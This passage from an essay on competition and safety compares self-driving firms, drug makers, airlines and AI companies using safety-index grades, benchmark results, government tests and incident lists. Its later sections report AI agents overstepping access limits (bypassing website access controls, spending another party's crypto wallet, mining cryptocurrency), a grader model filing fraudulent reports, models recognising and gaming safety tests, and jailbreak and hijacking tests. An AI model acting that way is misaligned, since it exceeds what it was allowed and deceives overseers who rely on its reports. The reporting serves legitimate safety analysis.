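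Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, had permission to run a similar service in the same city. In a 2025 study, Waymo researchers compared the company's crash rates over its first 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas, and found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. But Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses.

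Tesla has relied more than Waymo on its customers for testing. It sells driver-assistance software that the owner has to supervise, and it has let owners use unfinished versions since 2020. In August 2025, a jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a death in 2019 and ordered it to pay $243 million. Two months later, federal regulators opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports of cars running red lights and breaking other traffic laws. Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car. It has published less detail about its crashes than Waymo has. Most Teslas have a driver who can take over, so their crash rates aren't directly comparable with Waymo's.

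All four companies could spend billions, and all were new to driverless taxis. How far ahead or behind each company was explains more of the difference between them. The New York Times reported that in early 2018 Uber was struggling to average 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona, while Waymo's test cars in California averaged about 5,600. The roads and definitions differed, but Uber was clearly far behind. Cruise, however, was close to Waymo and had the same permission to charge for rides.

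The companies differed most clearly in their attitudes to testing. Waymo spent more than a decade on development before it opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, whereas Uber removed a human backup while its cars still needed a lot of help. The difference probably looks larger in hindsight than it was, since investigators examine a company's habits most closely after a crash. Waymo could also afford to be patient because Alphabet kept funding it. Waymo may have needed that money to be cautious, although Cruise had money too and wasn't cautious.

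### Why drug makers don't race to the bottom

Drug companies also gain a lot by being first to market. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were working with OpenAI at the time, asked why these companies don't all compete by skimping on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market forces make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. Together these pressures raise the minimum level of safety to one that regulators and consumers generally accept.

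They proposed this explanation without testing it, but the history of the industry supports it. In 1937, an established American company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid antibiotic without checking whether its solvent was poisonous. The drug killed more than 100 people. No law required a safety test until the following year, when Congress made drug makers show evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

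Even strict rules don't prevent every failure. Merck was rich and well respected when it began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, a few months after a rival launched Celebrex. Vioxx had passed the regulator's review, but Merck withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits.

AI companies face weaker versions of all three pressures:

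- Regulation: Neither California nor the EU requires a regulator to approve a chatbot before its release, whereas a drug company has to convince the regulator first.
- Liability: The largest chatbot cases so far have ended in private settlements, and harm from a weapon would be hard to trace to one model.
- Informed buyers: Askell and colleagues compared buyers of AI to passengers who can't judge aviation software. System cards and outside evaluations have since helped business customers, but those customers mostly want to know about risks to themselves.

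These pressures are weakest for catastrophes, so the drug industry's record is a better guide to how carefully companies will test a medical chatbot than to how they will guard against a pathogen.

Aviation also suggests that companies can compete hard without becoming more dangerous. Passengers' risk of death fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 7.9 million in 2008–17, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. Better technology explains much of the drop, but airlines in many countries also faced more competition, under safety rules that applied to all of them.

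### Rare disasters and few firms

Airlines make millions of flights a year, but the comparisons between new and established airlines depended on three or four crashes. For self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as American drivers. Nobody can run the equivalent test for an AI model that might help someone cause a pandemic.

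Regulators have also learned from disasters. After the ValuJet crash, the FAA finally required smoke detectors and fire suppression in cargo holds. We can't rely on learning this way when an accident might kill millions of people.

The small number of leading AI companies also makes it hard to compare incumbents with entrants, because a single accident among half a dozen developers could decide which group looks worse. Researchers can separate the effect of competition from other differences when they have data on 11,000 garages. Boeing and the self-driving companies resemble AI developers more closely than garages do, but there are too few such cases to support an average.

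The findings about motives therefore apply to AI better than the numbers do. Rapid growth, a shortage of money and customers who want fewer limits could all affect AI companies, but a 50% higher accident rate among new airlines doesn't mean AI start-ups will have 50% more accidents.

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they give researchers more data. The airlines in Rose's study had about 87 reported incidents per million flights in the 1980s, compared with about three accidents. The difference between small and large airlines was much clearer in the incident data. But careful airlines may report more incidents, which can make them look worse than careless ones.

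## Safety ratings and incident records of AI firms

For AI companies, the closest equivalents to decades of crash statistics are expert grades of their safety practices, tests of their models, and incident records.

### Grades for nine companies

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the most detailed grades. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The summer edition covers nine companies and uses evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous abilities and protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies in six areas, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute converted the grades to numbers (4 for an A, 0 for an F) and averaged them.

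The index measures what companies do and disclose about safety, not how much harm they cause. Only five of the 37 indicators cover models' test performance or serious incidents. The evidence comes mostly from the companies' own documents, which the institute had to assume were truthful. A company that tests its models carefully but publishes little would get a poor grade.

The institute also sent the companies a survey. The five that answered average 1.83, and the four that didn't (xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral) average 0.58. Part of this gap probably reflects a real difference in safety work, since a company that does little has little to report, but we can't tell how much.

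Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that several reviewers share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. Those concerns may make the grades harsh, but they would bias a comparison between companies only if the reviewers graded one kind of company more harshly than another.

### Two ways to sort the scores

The table groups the companies by origin and by capability. Google, Meta and Alibaba were large technology companies long before they sold chatbots, while the others started as AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leaders in capability. The followers include Z.ai, founded in Beijing in 2019, and the French company Mistral.

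| Company | Type | Position | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Younger | Leader | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Younger | Leader | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Established | Leader | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Established | Follower | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Younger | Follower | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Established | Follower | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | Younger | Follower | 1.17 | 0.65 |
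| DeepSeek | Younger | Follower | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Younger | Follower | – | 0.33 |

In July 2026, the three established companies had safety ratings of 2.01, 1.32 and 0.87, an average of 1.40. The six younger companies averaged 1.21, which is 0.19 lower, or about a fifth of a letter grade.

Sorting the firms by position gives a much larger difference. The three leaders averaged 2.32 (6.95/3) and the six followers averaged 0.75 (4.52/6), a gap of more than one and a half letter grades.

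Luck could easily explain the first difference, because 30 of the 84 ways to pick three companies out of nine give an average of at least 1.40. Only one of the 84 selections, the three leaders, averages as much as 2.32, so luck is a poor explanation for the second difference. The calculation doesn't show whether being ahead makes a company careful or whether something else explains both its lead and its care.

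The first difference also depends heavily on individual companies. Without Google, the established companies would average 1.10, below the younger companies' average. OpenAI is a young company but an incumbent in chatbots, and moving it to the established group would widen the gap from 0.19 to 0.62. The second difference is less sensitive to such changes. xAI has sometimes been close to the leaders, but counting it as one would still leave a gap of 1.13.

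The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), covered eight of the nine companies. The younger companies were then slightly ahead, averaging 1.66 against 1.39 for the established ones. By July they had fallen behind, because xAI and DeepSeek each lost more than half a point and Mistral joined with the lowest score of all. Without Mistral, the two groups would have been almost level in July. The leaders were well ahead in both editions, by 1.28 points in December and 1.56 in July.

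A company's score can fall even if the company hasn't become less careful. Two of the December reviewers left the panel and a new one joined, and the institute added indicators for serious incidents and military work. For the first time, xAI didn't answer the survey. But the July evidence also covered Grok's sexualised images of real people, which a reviewer cited in criticising xAI.

Even the three leaders scored no higher than a C+, and all three had weakened their pledges to pause development. None of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on the model the reviewers assessed. These trials compare how well people can do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. Anthropic had run some for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for its successor, Opus 4.7. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

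### Independent tests of the models

A company could have good procedures and a badly behaved model, or the reverse. The institute also collected results from tests designed by outside researchers, though it had none for Meta's latest model. Stanford University's HELM Safety checks for problems such as violent or discriminatory answers, and its AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies. The third column is an average of six tests by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which cover lying, harmful behaviour in games and resistance to misuse.

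| Model | HELM Safety (higher is better) | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 42.3 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 57.7 |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 47.1 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | 56.3 |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 54.5 |
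| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 69.3 |

The leaders' models did better on average in all three columns, but the groups overlap much more than they do in the index. Alibaba had the best score on HELM Safety and Z.ai on AIR-Bench, although both companies got a D- overall. Without Mistral, the leaders' advantage on AIR-Bench almost disappears (0.85 against 0.84). Some followers with poor safety procedures have evidently trained their models to refuse ordinary harmful requests.

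Two of Google's numbers look doubtful. Its HELM average leaves out a score of zero on a test of social bias, and including it would lower the average to 0.70. Even random guessing should beat zero on a multiple-choice test, so the model may have answered in the wrong format. Google's AIR-Bench average is lower than all four scores that make it up, which is impossible for an average.

One of the Center for AI Safety's tests is especially relevant to catastrophic harm because it uses hazardous questions about viruses that normally only an expert could answer. Scores range from 0 to 100, with higher scores for models that refuse fewer questions. Anthropic's model scored 42, xAI's 44 and OpenAI's 84, while Google's and the four others all scored 98 or more. Google, a leading company with enormous assets, did no better than followers that the reviewers had graded D- or F, and xAI, which failed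 the index, did nearly as well as Anthropic.

### Government tests of Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several models from Chinese follower firms. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their work, for example by sending phishing emails.

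The announcement included a statement from the US commerce secretary that "American AI dominates", so the agency wasn't a neutral judge. But its later results for Chinese companies were mixed. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model, and it refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused when testers asked it to build working attacks on software step by step without saying they meant harm. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

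Moonshot, another Chinese company, had a similar weakness. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 model didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking. The British and American testers also found Kimi K3 more capable at hacking than GLM-5.2.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's American competitors through online services, with any extra filters their developers had added. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own computers, which bypassed any filters in Z.ai's own service. This is a fair test of what a determined person could do, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its safeguards, but it is less fair as a test of how much effort Z.ai puts into protecting its ordinary customers.

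These results also bear on Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that a follower adds no danger until it overtakes the leader. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the most capable models. Defenders therefore have only a few months to prepare before a follower releases a similar model, and the follower cannot enforce safeguards on it.

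Models may also behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising a test to recognising one nearly as often as American models. If American models recognised tests more often before then, earlier comparisons may have made them look safer than they were. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which wants the United States to build alternatives to Chinese models, also warned that ordinary tests may miss differences in how those models behave.

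### Incidents at leading companies

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. It had no test specifically for flattery when it released the update. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Reputation is a weak deterrent to this kind of fault because customers may enjoy it, though some users complained publicly in this case. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI cited the withdrawal as proof that it can quickly replace a model everywhere. The event is evidence of OpenAI's ability to respond, but it also counts against the company's testing.

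Some of the most serious harm to third parties also involves OpenAI. In 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier, and about a dozen employees had reportedly recommended telling the police. OpenAI decided at the time that the account showed no credible or imminent plan. Altman later apologised, and OpenAI made its rules for contacting the police more flexible. The disputed decision came after the product's release, so an index of testing procedures would largely miss it.

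In 2026 OpenAI also began to publish cases in which its agents had acted without permission. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) described the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure rules in September. By mid-October the list had 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most happened in May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later.

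In one case, an internal model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet during testing and used it to pay for something it needed. Its written reasoning questioned whether it had permission, then concluded the money was "effectively abandoned." In October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

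Automatic graders may have encouraged some of this behaviour. In the hospital case, the grader marked some answers as correct despite how the model had obtained the data. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has argued that training rewards a model that cheats without being caught, which makes it more likely to cheat again. OpenAI has since cut off models' access to the live internet during training and testing.

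Most of these cases happened during training or testing, so the launch condition doesn't cover them. The leading companies' unreleased models pose the greatest danger because they are the most capable. The reviewers also graded OpenAI before most of these cases became public.

### Why incident counts mislead

The number of known incidents at a company depends on how many people use its products, how capable its models are and how much it discloses, so these lists alone don't show that OpenAI is the most careless AI company.

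Differences in disclosure can make incident counts a misleading measure of companies' relative safety. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly went against their users' intentions. Of the 24 that came from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post, and none from xAI. With the 19 cases OpenAI had published by October, OpenAI and Anthropic would be about level, even if neither had changed how carefully it worked.

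Lists based on news reports have a different bias, towards incidents at well-known companies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to identify incidents in press articles. One of its entries, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), describes a fault that the press might never have reported in a little-known company's model.

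The following hypothetical companies show how far apart the published and actual figures could be.

| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1,200 million | 10 million |
| Published incidents | 120 | 3 |
| Share of its incidents that it publishes | 80% | 10% |
| Actual incidents | 150 | 30 |
| Actual incidents per million users | 0.125 | 3 |

The large company has published 40 times as many incidents as the small one. Per user, however, the small company has published three times as many, and its actual rate of incidents per user is 24 times as high. The small company is more careless, but the large one still causes five times as many incidents in total, so a regulator with limited staff might reasonably start with the large company.

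Stronger models also attract more capable attackers. Anthropic said a group backed by the Chinese state used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, in a campaign it detected in September 2025. The attackers may have chosen Claude because it was good at the job. Anthropic published a report on the attack, but a company with poor monitoring might not have noticed it.

The law does little to make the record fairer. According to Fortune (2026), no American law required OpenAI to disclose agent incidents of this kind, though the EU's AI Act might. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover them. OpenAI said in September that the field had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

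The index's list of incidents mixes different kinds of events. Mistral's entry describes hackers stealing its code, and DeepSeek's includes a database of more than a million records that it left open. Alibaba's describes an agent that began mining cryptocurrency on the company's computers during training. Alibaba's firewall caught it, and its researchers described the episode in a paper. Meta's entry includes a $375 million penalty over child safety on its platforms. Meta had tried to keep any mention of AI chatbots out of evidence at the trial.

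### Other differences between the companies

The leaders' better grades might have little to do with being ahead, but country alone doesn't seem to explain them. All three leaders are American, yet the American followers, Meta and xAI, average only 0.99, far below the leaders' 2.32. Differences between countries also don't seem to mask a strong effect of being established, since the gaps within each country are small. Among the five American companies, the two established ones average 1.67 and the three younger ones 1.86. In China the order is reversed, with Alibaba at 0.87 and the two younger companies at 0.68.

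Chinese companies may also follow rules that an outside reviewer could miss. For example, China requires companies to label AI-generated content. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulations to make the comparison fairer. No Chinese company in the index is a leader, so we can't check whether leading would make a Chinese company more careful.

Among the followers, the three that let people download their best models (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral) average 0.56. The three that keep theirs private (Meta, Alibaba and xAI) average 0.95, still far below the leaders. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, which let businesses add the safety controls they need and let outsiders examine the models. This is a reasonable objection to some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has published no safety framework.

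Companies may also release weights because they are behind. A company that can't win customers with the best model can offer them one they can run and alter themselves. If so, comparing only companies with the same policy on weights would hide one way that falling behind makes releases riskier. Meta fits this explanation only loosely, because it used to release the weights of its main models and now keeps its best one private, although it is still behind the leading companies. The Llama model that failed to block 96% of the harmful requests in the test with DeepSeek's R1 dates from when Meta still released its main models' weights, so weak safeguards on downloadable models aren't limited to young or Chinese companies.

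The aims of Anthropic's founders probably explain part of its score. They left OpenAI over safety, and the company might have been careful whatever its market position. Without Anthropic, the younger companies would average 0.92, which would widen the established companies' advantage to 0.48. The other two leaders would still average 2.15. But the founders of OpenAI and DeepMind also expected AI to become very powerful, and that belief may have led them both to start early and to study the dangers. If so, it would explain both the companies' technical lead and their better grades.

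Money for safety staff also matters, but less consistently than we might expect. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. Meta had about 1,900 times as much but scored less than half a point higher. A system card or a round of outside tests takes up a larger share of a small company's budget, so very low revenue may explain some missing documents. Low revenue is a weaker excuse for Z.ai now that its shares are worth about $65 billion, and it does not explain the score of Alibaba, which could afford a large safety team but scored slightly lower than Z.ai.
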